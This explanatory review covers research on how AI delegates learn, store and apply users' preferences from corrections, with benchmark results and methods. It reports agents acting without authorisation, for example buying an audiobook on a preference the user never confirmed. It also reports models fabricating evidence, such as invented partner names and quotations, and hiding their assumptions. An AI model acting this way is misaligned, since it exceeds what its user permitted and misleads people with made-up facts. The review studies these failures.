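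CIPHER still performed far worse than it could have with the true preferences. Its most common failure on summaries was to misread an edit, for example by missing that the user wanted short sentences. When three people edited 20 summaries, they made about twice as many changes to CIPHER's summaries as to those written with the true preference. But they were following a style the researchers had given them, so the test didn't involve their own tacit preferences.

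For the calendar, the method's success would depend on what counts as similar. Tuesday's request is probably more similar to another request from the same supplier than to a colleague's request for 9:00, so CIPHER would tend to learn a rule about the supplier, even if the user cared only about mornings.

### Preferences that depend on context

A small detail can change which preference applies. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who wants a paper to focus on classical methods when writing with Dr. Chen, but to embrace computational methods when writing with Dr. Park. Two requests for help with a paper could be almost identical apart from the name.

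*CUPID* contains 756 histories of simulated users, each with eight earlier conversations in which feedback gradually reveals what the user wants in different contexts. A model must then infer the preference relevant to a new request. The best of ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, recovered 65% of what the user wanted, but only 49% of what it inferred was correct. When the researchers gave it only the relevant conversations, these figures rose to 85% and 70%. Choosing the wrong conversations therefore accounted for roughly half of its shortfall. Kim and colleagues also examined 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers and found that 86% used a preference from the wrong context.

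Most models did best when the user had changed their mind over time. Further analysis suggested they simply relied on the latest conversations, where the new preference usually appeared. A delegate that did the same might apply yesterday's correction about a supplier to today's request from a colleague, even though it would seem to handle changes of mind well.

All ten models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. The test was also simpler than real life, since a single person, place or tool determined each preference. In practice, whether the user accepts a 9:00 meeting may depend on who is asking, how long the meeting will take and what else is happening that week.

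### CLIPR and its written rules

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system that keeps one short list of written rules and uses it for every decision. CLIPR starts with example requests and possible responses to each, with no record of which ones the user prefers. A language model looks for "preference dimensions", features that differ between the responses and that the conversation hasn't yet settled, such as temperature and sweetness for drinks. It asks the user about them and turns the answers into rules such as "Avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch; morning is fine."

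A second component, the critic, tracks how often the user accepts CLIPR's decisions. It considers stepping in when

average past accuracy − latest accuracy > α × standard deviation of past accuracy

In the main tests α was 1.5, so the critic ignored ordinary fluctuations in accuracy. After a larger drop, the critic checks whether the rules caused it, asks the user a question and may propose a revision. CLIPR adopts the revision only if the revised rules do at least as well as the old ones on decisions the user has already judged.

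That last check helps with scope. If the critic proposed "Hold all meetings in the afternoon", CLIPR would test the rule against the colleague's 9:00 meeting that the user accepted last week, and the rule would fail. But the check can't detect a rule that is too wide only in situations that haven't come up yet. Hyk and Saisubramanian also tested the check with a simulated user who gave misleading answers. CLIPR rejected 25 of 33 proposed revisions, and the check improved accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points.

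CLIPR assumes that the user's preferences stay the same, that the examples cover the dimensions that matter, and that the user accepts or rejects every decision and names the better option after a rejection. The last assumption would be hard to meet with a calendar, because users don't respond to most bookings.

The main tests used three collections of household tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 simulated users with invented preferences. The scores are the percentage of decisions that matched those preferences, averaged over four models. GATE, an earlier method, also asks questions but gives the model the conversation itself instead of rules.

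| Task | CLIPR | CIPHER | GATE | No preference information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear requests to a kitchen robot (AmbiK) | 83% | 73% | 64% | 50% |
| Where to put household objects (Housekeep) | 48% | 44% | 34% | 28% |
| Which item to fetch (Mobile Manipulation) | 67% | 58% | 60% | 31% |

CLIPR also needed up to 96% fewer calls to a language model than CIPHER.

In a study with 30 people, CLIPR made 84% of decisions correctly on kitchen tasks like those it had asked about, compared with 70% for GATE and 61% for CIPHER. On tasks with new objects or settings, the scores were 87%, 85% and 81%, and CLIPR's lead over GATE was not statistically significant. The study used the same fixed preferences for all methods, so it didn't test preferences that change.

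CLIPR did better with rules than GATE did with a transcript, whereas most agents in *The Memory Trap* behaved more safely with a transcript than with their own notes. These findings are compatible because a short rule is easy to apply, even where it doesn't belong. Hyk and Saisubramanian's new tasks changed the objects and the setting but kept the underlying preferences, so the rules still applied. Liang and colleagues chose tasks where the agents should not have applied their notes.

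### Rules a user can read and change

If a delegate writes down a rule it has learned, such as "Hold all meetings in the afternoon", the user can change "all meetings" to "meetings with this supplier", or delete the rule. The user has no practical way to check what the delegate has learned if it is stored in a model's weights instead.

Showing the user a list of rules also helps catch rules that didn't come from them. In a case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant suggested audiobooks narrated by their authors. The user didn't respond to this and asked when their passport expired. The memory system recorded the suggestion as the user's preference, and all four agents tested later bought an audiobook on that basis without asking. The user could have spotted the mistake immediately in a list of rules.

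In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested whether a model becomes more accurate when people can correct its inferences about their preferences. They had about 900 people choose between films or between answers to moral dilemmas. After a choice, some participants saw the model's inferences about how much they liked or disliked features such as emotional depth. In one version they could confirm or remove each inference, and in another they could change its strength. Using this feedback improved the model's predictions of other choices, and participants preferred the resulting descriptions of their tastes.

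A written rule can also include its scope. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write records with four parts: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, its scope, and whether it still holds. A request for oat milk might have the scope "this delivery only", so that it doesn't affect the next order. Compared with plain notes, the extra parts improved answers to questions about users by only 1.3 and 1.9 percentage points with two agents. On tasks such as ordering food, agents with the full records had slightly higher average scores, but those with plain notes more often succeeded in all four attempts. The extra parts may be more useful to a person checking the records, but Lu and colleagues didn't test this. Their system also rewrites the records from the full history whenever the history or the request changes, so it would need a way to keep a user's edits.

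People may also approve rules that still lead to mistakes, because a rule can look right to someone who hasn't thought of the cases where it fails. In the CLIPR study, 97% of participants agreed that the rules represented their preferences accurately, yet the system got 13–16% of decisions wrong.

### What a sentence leaves out

Some preferences are hard to write as rules because they involve trade-offs. A user might accept an early meeting if the client is important, the meeting is short and the rest of the week is quiet. "Avoid mornings unless the meeting is important" is easy to read, but the delegate still has to work out what counts as important. A reward function could weight each consideration, but few users could check the weights. Hyk and Saisubramanian leave more complex conditional preferences to future work. CLIPR's lowest score was on Housekeep, where the user had a separate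 preference for each kind of object and a short list of rules could not easily cover them.

How much a written description loses probably depends on the subject. Spangher and colleagues found a bigger loss for humour and creative writing than for code or law. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that 10 to 15 named features captured 14–17% of the variation among moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% among chatbot answers. Much of the remaining variation may not matter to anyone, so these figures don't measure how much of a preference is missing. But the best possible set of the same size would have captured about seven times as much of the variation among chatbot answers, and only about twice as much for the other subjects. Easily named features may therefore be a poor summary of how two pieces of writing differ.

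A delegate can keep the original corrections alongside the rule. If the user wrote "Not at nine, I'm useless before coffee", the rule might become "Hold meetings in the afternoon", but the original message suggests that 11:00 could be fine. The delegate could reread that message when a request doesn't clearly fit the rule, and use later corrections to widen or narrow the rule's scope, as Zhou and colleagues do for coding agents in *TellOnce*.

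## Applying a learned preference in later tasks

Suppose the delegate has correctly learned that the user wants all meetings in the afternoon, and has saved this as a rule. A week later a colleague asks for a 9 a.m. meeting, and the delegate accepts. It may have failed to find the rule, or it may have found it and booked the meeting anyway. A better memory would help only in the first case.

Zhou and colleagues call the difference between having a preference available and following it the access–compliance gap.

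### Knowing a preference without following it

To measure the gap, Zhou and colleagues collected 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents over about two months. They found 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction, for example by leaving debug files behind. They built 19 test tasks from these cases, with 29 checks of whether an agent followed the person's preferences. The prompts never mentioned the preferences, and the agents' memories and rules came only from the other 123 cases. The table shows the average compliance of six models.

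| What the agent had | Compliance |
|---|---|
| The task only | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a widely used memory system | 42.5% |
| The rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with explicit conditions and a checker | 70.1% |

Agents complied with the preferences almost a third of the time without any help, presumably because some of them, like deleting debug files, are ordinary good practice. Giving agents every rule eliminated only about a third of the remaining violations. Agents would acknowledge a correction or repeat the rule in their plan, then lose track of it or treat it as less important than finishing the task. Removing irrelevant rules made no real difference, so they were probably not the main problem. The corrections all came from one person, so the percentages could be quite different for someone else.

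The gap also appears in ordinary conversation. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of 50 invented users. They tested each preference with a direct question, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?", and with a request that the preference should affect, such as planning a spring picnic. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its prompt, acted on only about two thirds of the preferences it could recall. Systems did worst on preferences about health and therapy, where mistakes can be most serious. The researchers give the example of an agent that learns of a peanut allergy while polishing an email, then recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

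*Leto* (2026) tested several memory systems and found that agents followed a preference 21–45 percentage points more often when it appeared in their context than when it didn't. But even when it appeared, they followed it only 32–64% of the time, depending on the system. The form of the memory can also make a large difference. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, acted on 16% of the preferences it recalled from full transcripts and 55% of those it recalled from Mem0's short notes.

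### From a correction to a check

Zhou and colleagues built *TellOnce*, which some papers cite as TRACE, to narrow the gap. Like CIPHER and CLIPR, it gives the model written preferences without changing the model's weights, but it also checks whether the agent's work satisfies them.

First, a language model picks out requests that might apply to later tasks, including doubtful ones. It must support its interpretation with exact quotations from the user, which makes it harder to attribute the assistant's ideas to the user.

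Next, the system sets the scope of the preference. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" expires with the task, whereas "in this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for the project. The system stores any conditions and exceptions with the rule. If the scope is still unclear after it searches the session for more context, the system stores nothing.

The system then compares the new request with its existing rules. If the user once asked for concise answers, "be detailed this time" leaves that rule in place, but "from now on, be more detailed" changes it. The system removes a requirement only if the user explicitly retracts it. Even then, it may help to keep a record. In an example from Lu and colleagues, an agent's record marked an old preference as withdrawn, so the agent could recognise three rewordings of it and avoid acting on them.

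After that, the system tries to turn the rule into a check. A short program can enforce a word limit, but most rules need a language model to judge whether the agent followed them. For example, if the user wants to keep comments that explain why the code contains a workaround, the check compares the file before and after an edit. It passes if the agent rewords the explanation and fails if the agent removes the explanation but leaves the workaround. Before the system uses a check, it writes three to nine test cases, and a separate model call labels them without seeing the expected answers. If the labels don't match those answers, the system revises the check. The system keeps a clear rule in the prompt as guidance if it never gets a reliable check, and ignores ambiguous rules.

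Checks can run before the agent acts, after it produces a file, and before it replies. A failed check can block an action or send work back for revision, up to three times per message in the main tests. If there isn't enough evidence to judge, the check returns "unknown", which doesn't count as compliance. The agent can appeal once if it thinks a check is wrong. The user's current instructions override every stored rule.

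A calendar delegate could check "Hold all meetings in the afternoon" by comparing the time of each booking with noon. "Be warm with clients, but don't sound desperate" would be much harder to check. In a separate test with 31 clearly specified rules, the system declined to write checks for 19 because the available evidence could not show whether an agent had complied. Only 8 rules got a check that passed all its test cases. The system also found 93% of the rules relevant to a task when 47 were stored, but 80% when 497 were stored.

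*TellOnce* would probably learn nothing from "No, move it to the afternoon", because the words don't show whether the user means only Tuesday. Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 192 instructions. It stored none of the 72 that were temporary or didn't make clear when they applied, and it accepted 113 of the 120 that were meant to last. This caution should prevent many of the overgeneralised notes in *The Memory Trap*. But several vague corrections can together be good evidence of a tacit preference, and a system that discards each one can't combine them. *TellOnce* is therefore best suited to preferences that users can state after something has gone wrong.

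### What the checks add

The main experiment used tasks from ClawArena, where files change while the agent works, and from the travel-planning part of MemoryArena. Three simulated users with hidden preferences corrected the agents during a set of learning tasks. Zhou and colleagues then froze what each system had learned and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. The table shows how often an answer violated at least one preference. PGMem was the best of the competing memory systems.

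| Tasks | Model | No memory | PGMem | *TellOnce* rules as text | Full *TellOnce* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 54.6% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 58.7% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 16.8% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 12.6% |
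| MemoryArena | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 18.2% | 14.5% |

On travel planning, the written rules accounted for most of the drop in violations, and selecting and checking the rules lowered the violation rate by only three or four more percentage points. On ClawArena, selecting and checking them lowered it by 17 to 20 points, but Claude Haiku 4.5 still broke a preference in more than two thirds of its answers. The agents' task scores hardly changed.

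These numbers warrant caution because a single model, GPT-6 Luna, played the users, wrote and ran the checks, and scored the final answers. The scorer didn't know which system had produced an answer, but if it misunderstood a preference in the same way as the checker, it would count the mistake as compliance. *TellOnce* also uses extra computation, and the comparison didn't equalise computation across systems.

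The simulated users are another weakness. Zhou and colleagues tested the simulation method on 790 moments from the work of five AI researchers. It caught about 95% of the moments when a researcher had made a correction, but identified the preference behind the correction only 67% of the time.

### Improvement over repeated sessions

A user would expect to correct a delegate less often as they keep working with it. *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 simulated users, who each solved 20 problems with an agent, one per session. Each user had three preferences about how the agent should help, such as numbered steps or answers of at most three sentences. When the agent violated a preference, the user objected and made no progress until it complied. After each session, the agent wrote notes for the next one. The table gives averages over five kinds of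 problem for the agent based on Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024.

| What the agent had | Objections per session | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 2.98 | 41.8% |
| Mem0 | 2.19 | 43.3% |
| Its own notes | 1.96 | 46.4% |
| The user's exact preferences | 1.61 | 46.3% |

The notes prevented about one objection per session, three quarters as many as knowing the exact preferences prevented. Objections fell fastest over the first five sessions. But an agent that knew every preference from the start still drew 1.6 objections per session, which learning more about the user would not have prevented.

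Trying to satisfy a preference can also make the task harder. The simulated users solved 62% of the problems when they had no preferences, and fewer when they did. Part of the difference comes from the study's design, since users with preferences ignored any help that came in the wrong form. A real person would probably still use a correct answer that was too long.

Mehri and colleagues also ran a study with 19 people over three sessions. In coding tasks, the median conversation fell from 8 turns to 6 with the note-taking agent and rose from 8 to 10 without memory. Participants said the learned preferences worked less well than preferences they restated during a session, and personalisation was weaker when the tasks switched between writing, mathematics and coding. The researchers assigned most of the participants' preferences, and the simulated users stated theirs outright whenever they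 objected, so neither test shows how fast an agent would learn tacit preferences.

### When following a preference makes an answer worse

*ProcessPrefBench* uses preferences from real work. Each of its 66 cases pairs an earlier conversation with another task to which the same person thought their preference should apply. Yang and Liu gave three models the task alone, with the earlier conversation, or with the model's own summary of the preference and an instruction to apply it. Another model scored each answer from 0 (ignored the preference) to 2 (the preference changed the answer's reasoning, organisation, conclusion or delivery).

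The earlier conversation raised the average score by 0.204 points and the summary by 0.244, with no reliable difference between the two. These gains are small, considering that the researchers had already picked out the relevant conversation, which a delegate would have to find among hundreds.

In the product analysis case, the summaries themselves were wrong. The user had said they cared about who used the products and how. All three models instead recorded a preference for credible data, a theme of the research plan that the assistant had proposed just before the correction. When the user later asked about another product, one model rated the credibility of its figures but said little about the product's users. Checking that response against the stored rule would not have revealed the error, because the model had followed the rule.

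The models also invented more evidence when they had a preference to follow. The share of answers with fabricated evidence rose from 5.8% with the task alone to 10.1% with the earlier conversation and 10.4% with the summary. In one case, an investment analyst had told the assistant to give her a name instead of explaining how to find it. Later she asked which partner at a venture firm had led each of about fifteen investments. The material didn't include this information, but DeepSeek V4 Flash named a partner for every investment, with dates and quotations. When the researchers ran it again, it named different partners for several of the companies.

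The analyst wanted direct answers, and the model produced answers that looked direct even though it didn't have the facts. A calendar delegate could make the same mistake. If a user complains that it declines invitations too vaguely, it may start inventing specific reasons why the user can't attend.

The size of this effect is uncertain. One of the two users co-wrote the paper, and one user supplied 52 of the 66 cases. None of the models was among the strongest of 2026, and GPT-4o, the oldest, showed no increase in fabrication. The judging model flagged severe failures in 12 of 30 sampled answers, while two human raters found them in only 4 and 3. The true rates could therefore be lower, and Yang and Liu did not use human ratings to confirm the increase.

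*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) includes a similar failure, in which an agent's memory of a user changes its answer to a factual question. It recommends letting memory affect how an agent presents facts, but not the facts themselves. Under that rule, the analyst's assistant should have said directly that the material didn't name the partners.

### When preferences do not settle the choice

A delegate can also know a user's preferences accurately and still not know what they would choose. Suppose a user ranks four meeting times from best to worst: 14:00, 15:00, 11:00 and 9:00. The delegate has to book two meetings and can get either 14:00 and 9:00 or 15:00 and 11:00. The ranking doesn't settle which pair is better, because one pair contains both the best and the worst time. The better choice depends on how much the user dislikes 9:00.

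Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models questions of this kind. The models almost always chose the bundle containing the highest-ranked item, even when the other bundle had twenty items and the one they chose had only that item. They rarely mentioned that they were making an assumption. When the researchers let them write code, the models built the same assumption into their programs and got every undetermined question about bundles wrong.

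Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer helped on some tasks. But when the task was to infer which of two items a person preferred from a list of pairwise comparisons, it also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that answer even if the comparisons implied a preference. Without the option, GPT-5.2 sometimes gave up before following a chain of comparisons to the end. A delegate with this weakness would ask the user questions it could have answered itself. Explicitly telling the models not to make assumptions didn't reliably help. All four models are now at least about a year old, and stronger ones may do better.

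A delegate often has to choose anyway. If the meetings are easy to move, it can book 14:00 and 9:00 and mention that it guessed. Hiding the guess is worse, because the user may not realise there was anything to correct. If the delegate then treats their silence as approval, it will store its own assumption as the user's preference.

### When to ask or hold back

If a question would reveal the right answer, the delegate should ask when

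(1 − p) × cost of a mistake > cost of interrupting the user

where p is the probability that the delegate's intended action is right. Suppose wrongly declining an important client is 50 times as bad as an interruption. The delegate should then ask unless it is at least 98% sure. If wrongly moving an internal meeting is only three times as bad as an interruption, 67% is enough.

The formula depends on a good estimate of p, and a model that fails to account for its own assumptions will overestimate it. For actions that are high-stakes or hard to undo, it seems safer to run a separate check every time, whatever the model's estimate of p.

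The delegate also needs permission to act on a preference. A user's dislike of sales pitches doesn't authorise the delegate to reject them. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* tested this with pairs of invented histories in which an assistant proposed a standing arrangement, such as declining all sales pitches. The user accepted the proposal in one history and ignored it in the other. An agent passed if it later acted on the accepted proposal and asked about the ignored one. Even with the full history, Qwen3.8-Flash passed on 14% of pairs and DeepSeek-Flash on 7%. In 71% of the errors made with the full history, the agents had the evidence they needed.

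The researchers then added a record of what the user had accepted and a check before any consequential action. With one memory system, this cut unauthorised actions from 44% to 8% for Qwen and from 30% to 9% for DeepSeek. Qwen still passed only 51% of pairs and DeepSeek only 36%. Both models are small, but the approach doesn't depend on the model. A calendar delegate could use it before declining a meeting or writing to a client.

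A delegate also needs to be careful when applying a user's preferences to decisions that affect other people. *MemSyco-Bench* includes cases in which an agent applies one user's tolerance for uncertainty to a decision for a group. A user may accept risky flight connections, but that gives a delegate booking a team trip no evidence that the user's colleagues would.

People also reveal through corrections how often they want a delegate to ask. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, simulated four users, based on characters from television comedies, over 99 sessions. Some of the users' preferences about how the agent should collaborate with them differed between work and personal life, and some changed after an agent's action had an unwanted result. Keeping memory in files helped agents choose the right behaviour, but the agents also applied preferences outside the context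 where they had learned them. Even with the correct preference, agents often fell back on their usual habits.

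## Training a model on users' replies

An agent that has a preference in its notes can still fall back on its usual habits. Training can change those habits by adjusting the model's weights, so the model no longer needs a reminder. Researchers have trained models on follow-up messages in three ways. A model can learn from how its answer would have changed had it seen the user's reply, from a reward model that predicts user satisfaction, or from rewritten versions of answers that users objected to. None of these methods needs the paid judges used in the comparison-based pipeline, but all of them depend on replies that people wrote for reasons other than training a model.

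### Comparing an answer with hindsight

Language models can often fix a mistake once the user has pointed it out. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability for training. Its method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), trains a model to answer as it would have if it had seen the user's reply beforehand.

In their example, a user writes, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model answers, "YES, water is wet," and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." SDPO now gives the same model the original request together with the complaint, and a note to use this future message as guidance. This informed copy doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the old one token by token, and the method records how likely the copy would have been to write each token. The score of a token is

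A = log p(token | context, follow-up) − log p(token | context)

where the context includes the earlier tokens of the answer. Suppose the model originally had a 60% chance of adding a comma after "YES", and the informed copy has a 3% chance. The comma then scores log(0.03/0.6), or about −3. If the chance of "YES" itself rises from 70% to 90%, it scores about +0.25. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely, which on average pulls the model towards its informed copy. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the part that was right.

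The model can learn more this way when the feedback is more precise. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) gave the informed copy a separate critic's step-by-step critique of the model's reasoning. The trained model scored 16 points higher than one trained on a binary reward, and 5 points higher than one whose informed copy was given a reference solution instead. Few users write critiques that detailed, and a delegate would presumably learn much less from a reply like "no, not like that".

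The scores also depend on the kind of reply. When a user follows an email draft with "What is 27*4?", all the scores are close to zero, so the model hardly changes. When the user asks for a formal, professional rewrite, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get strongly negative scores. Kleine Buening and colleagues expect the model to write work emails more formally from then on. But the user may have wanted only this email to be formal, and SDPO has no step for determining how widely a reply applies. After "No, move it to the afternoon", training would make 9:00 less likely for similar requests, and what counts as similar would depend on the network. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) addresses this problem with a method that tries to separate the corrections, preferences and new requests in a single reply and learn from each within its proper scope.

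### Does the score measure what the user wants?

Kleine Buening and colleagues connect these scores to the user's reward function through three assumptions, which they call clearly idealised:

- The user picks replies by a version of the Boltzmann formula. The chance of reply o is its usual chance in conversation x, multiplied by exp(r(x, y, o)) and rescaled, where r(x, y, o) is the user's reward when the model answers y and the user replies o.
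- The informed copy updates as Bayes' rule requires. It multiplies the original probability of each answer by the chance that this answer would draw this reply.
- The reward of an answer, r(x, y), is the average of r(x, y, o) over the replies the user might give.

The score for a whole answer, averaged over those replies, is then

r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where Z(x, y) is the number that makes the user's reply probabilities add up to one. Training on the scores would therefore resemble training on a reward that nobody has observed.

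The resemblance is loose, though, because Z also depends on the answer. If one answer is a point better than another whatever the user replies, both terms rise by one point and the score stays the same. The Bayesian assumption also fits the water example badly. People write "I said YES or NO only" after long answers, so by Bayes' rule the complaint makes a long answer more probable. But the informed copy favours a short one, presumably because it is prompted to treat the message as guidance. The mathematics gives some intuition for the method, but only experiments can justify using it.

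### What the training changed

The main training data came from WildFeedback, a selection of about 3% of WildChat's conversations that contain signs of feedback. About 14,000 of these conversations had a follow-up message, and they yielded about 50,000 interactions. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the original answers, so the models in the experiment learned from complaints about other models' answers.

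The table shows scores before and after training. The two Olmo models are successive stages of one model, the first trained on example answers and the second also on comparisons. The last column shows the results of training on an equally large random sample of WildChat instead of WildFeedback.

| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B, examples only | Olmo3-7B, with comparisons | Qwen3-8B, random chats |
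|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 34.3 → 35.2 | 50.4 → 51.8 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 83.9 → 84.5 |
| Mathematics and coding (ArenaHard) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
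| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 23.7 → 24.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

Most scores rose, but many of the changes are a few tenths of a point and could be due to chance. Qwen3-4B improved most on general requests and got worse at mathematics and coding, as did Qwen3-8B when it learned from random chats. The gains didn't come from copying the answers in the data, since training Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

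These tests measure general quality, so Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether SDPO could adapt a model to one user. Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a simulated user who wanted them concise, casual and easy for beginners. A judge preferred the adapted model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. This matched or exceeded what the original model achieved with the user's preferences in its prompt. In another run, the user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, and the model soon adapted to them. Qwen3-8B also learned three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each, without losing the earlier ones.

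The simulated users made this easy by replying to every answer, commenting only on the preferences in their profile, and stating those preferences openly. In each test the same model played both the user and the judge, and the judge was told to ignore factual errors. A calendar delegate might take months to receive 50 replies about its bookings, and many of those would be about scheduling conflicts or mistakes, such as a dentist's appointment or a wrong time zone, rather than the person's preferences.

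### Predicting how satisfied users will be

Peng and colleagues used follow-up messages to train a reward model, WildReward. After sorting replies by the satisfaction they expressed, they discarded the neutral ones and numbered the other levels from 1 to 4: rejection, error correction, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. The reward model reads a conversation and an answer and estimates three probabilities, namely that the user's reaction will be above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The answer's score is

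R = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. This technique, ordinal regression, uses the order of the levels without assuming that they are equally far apart. It also doesn't need a second answer for comparison.

The larger version of WildReward beat only one of eight conventional reward models on RewardBench, a widely used test. But it scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer may be written in a better style, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional model. Peng and colleagues suggest that users tend to complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. When they used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B on answers that Llama wrote during training, Llama's average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. Training with a conventional reward model raised it to 60.4. With answers prepared in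 advance, WildReward raised the average only to 58.6.

A few wrong labels can make a model much less accurate. When 572 of its training labels wrongly counted against justified refusals, the smaller WildReward model rightly preferred a refusal in 28.5% of test cases. Correcting those labels raised the share to 90.4%.

The "positive engagement" level is also questionable. Peng and colleagues treat relevant follow-up questions as a sign that the answer was good, but Liu and colleagues count a request for something the answer lacked as negative feedback. The same question about a delegate's travel plan could therefore raise the plan's score in one system and lower it in the other.

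WildReward also improved when the same amount of data came from more users, but its scores describe what users like on average.

### Rewriting the answer for a particular user

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, trained a model to take each user's preferences into account. A language model summarised each WildChat user's past conversations into a "persona", a short description of their preferences. When a user had asked for changes to an answer, the model rewrote the answer to include them, and the researchers used DPO to train the model to prefer the rewrite, given the persona. For requests that had drawn no feedback, the model wrote 64 answers, and a reward model given the persona picked the best and the worst as a training pair.

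The table shows how often OpenAI's o3 picked the trained model's answers over ChatGPT's original ones. Every model had the user's persona in its prompt.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Fits the user better | Better overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 31.3% |
| Rewrites that ignore the user's feedback | 54.6% | 47.3% |
| Rewrites that follow the user's feedback | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Reward model that ignores the persona | 54.2% | 48.4% |
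| Reward model that reads the persona | 62.3% | 52.5% |

Rewriting without any feedback produced about two thirds of the overall gain, and adding feedback produced the rest. Ten people who compared answers preferred the model trained on feedback to the untrained one 73% of the time, and the model trained on persona-based rewards 74% of the time. But they were judging answers to other people's requests, so they could only guess what the original user would have thought.

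Jin and colleagues found that filtering was essential. They discarded a rewrite if the reward model scored it below the original, and removed other low-quality examples. Training on rewrites raised the user-based score by 23.4 points with filtering and by 2.5 without it. They list feedback that is "misaligned with common expectations" as one kind of noise. The reward model reads the persona, but if that summary misses an unusual preference, the filter may discard the evidence for it.

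### The dispute over noise

Researchers disagree about whether the content of users' feedback makes good training data. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) extracted about 174,000 pieces of feedback from LMSYS conversations and trained three small models on 8,448 answers users had praised. A human judge preferred the trained models to the untrained ones in 69%, 81.5% and 77% of comparisons. Adding answers users had criticised raised the largest model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 78% to 79%.

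The untrained models had never learned to hold a conversation, so almost any chat data would have helped them. In a test of this, GPT-4 preferred the largest model trained on randomly chosen chats to the untrained model 75% of the time. Choosing praised answers instead therefore raised that rate by about three percentage points.

Liu and colleagues took answers that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write new ones, either from the request alone or with the old answer and the complaint as well. A reward model given the complaint scored the version written with it higher in only 48% of cases on LMSYS conversations, and in 19% when the reward model wasn't given the complaint. They then trained two models on each kind of answer, using 20,000 conversations in each case. The MT-Bench benchmark has 80 short questions written by researchers, while WildBench has longer, more complex requests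 from real users.

| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, without → with feedback | WildBench, without → with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Training on feedback helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on complaints learns to guess at unspoken wishes, which makes its answers worse when the request already spells everything out. If so, the model is applying corrections too broadly. One person's "Add more detail" might lead it to add unwanted detail for someone else who had asked for exactly what they wanted.

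Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation instead. They made four faulty versions of each of 500 good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it would delete every user, not just the inactive ones. Two models then revised the faulty answers, with and without simulated feedback that explained the fix. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 real complaints. They then took the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better.

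| Model and data | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the only fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 43% | 78% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% | 54% |

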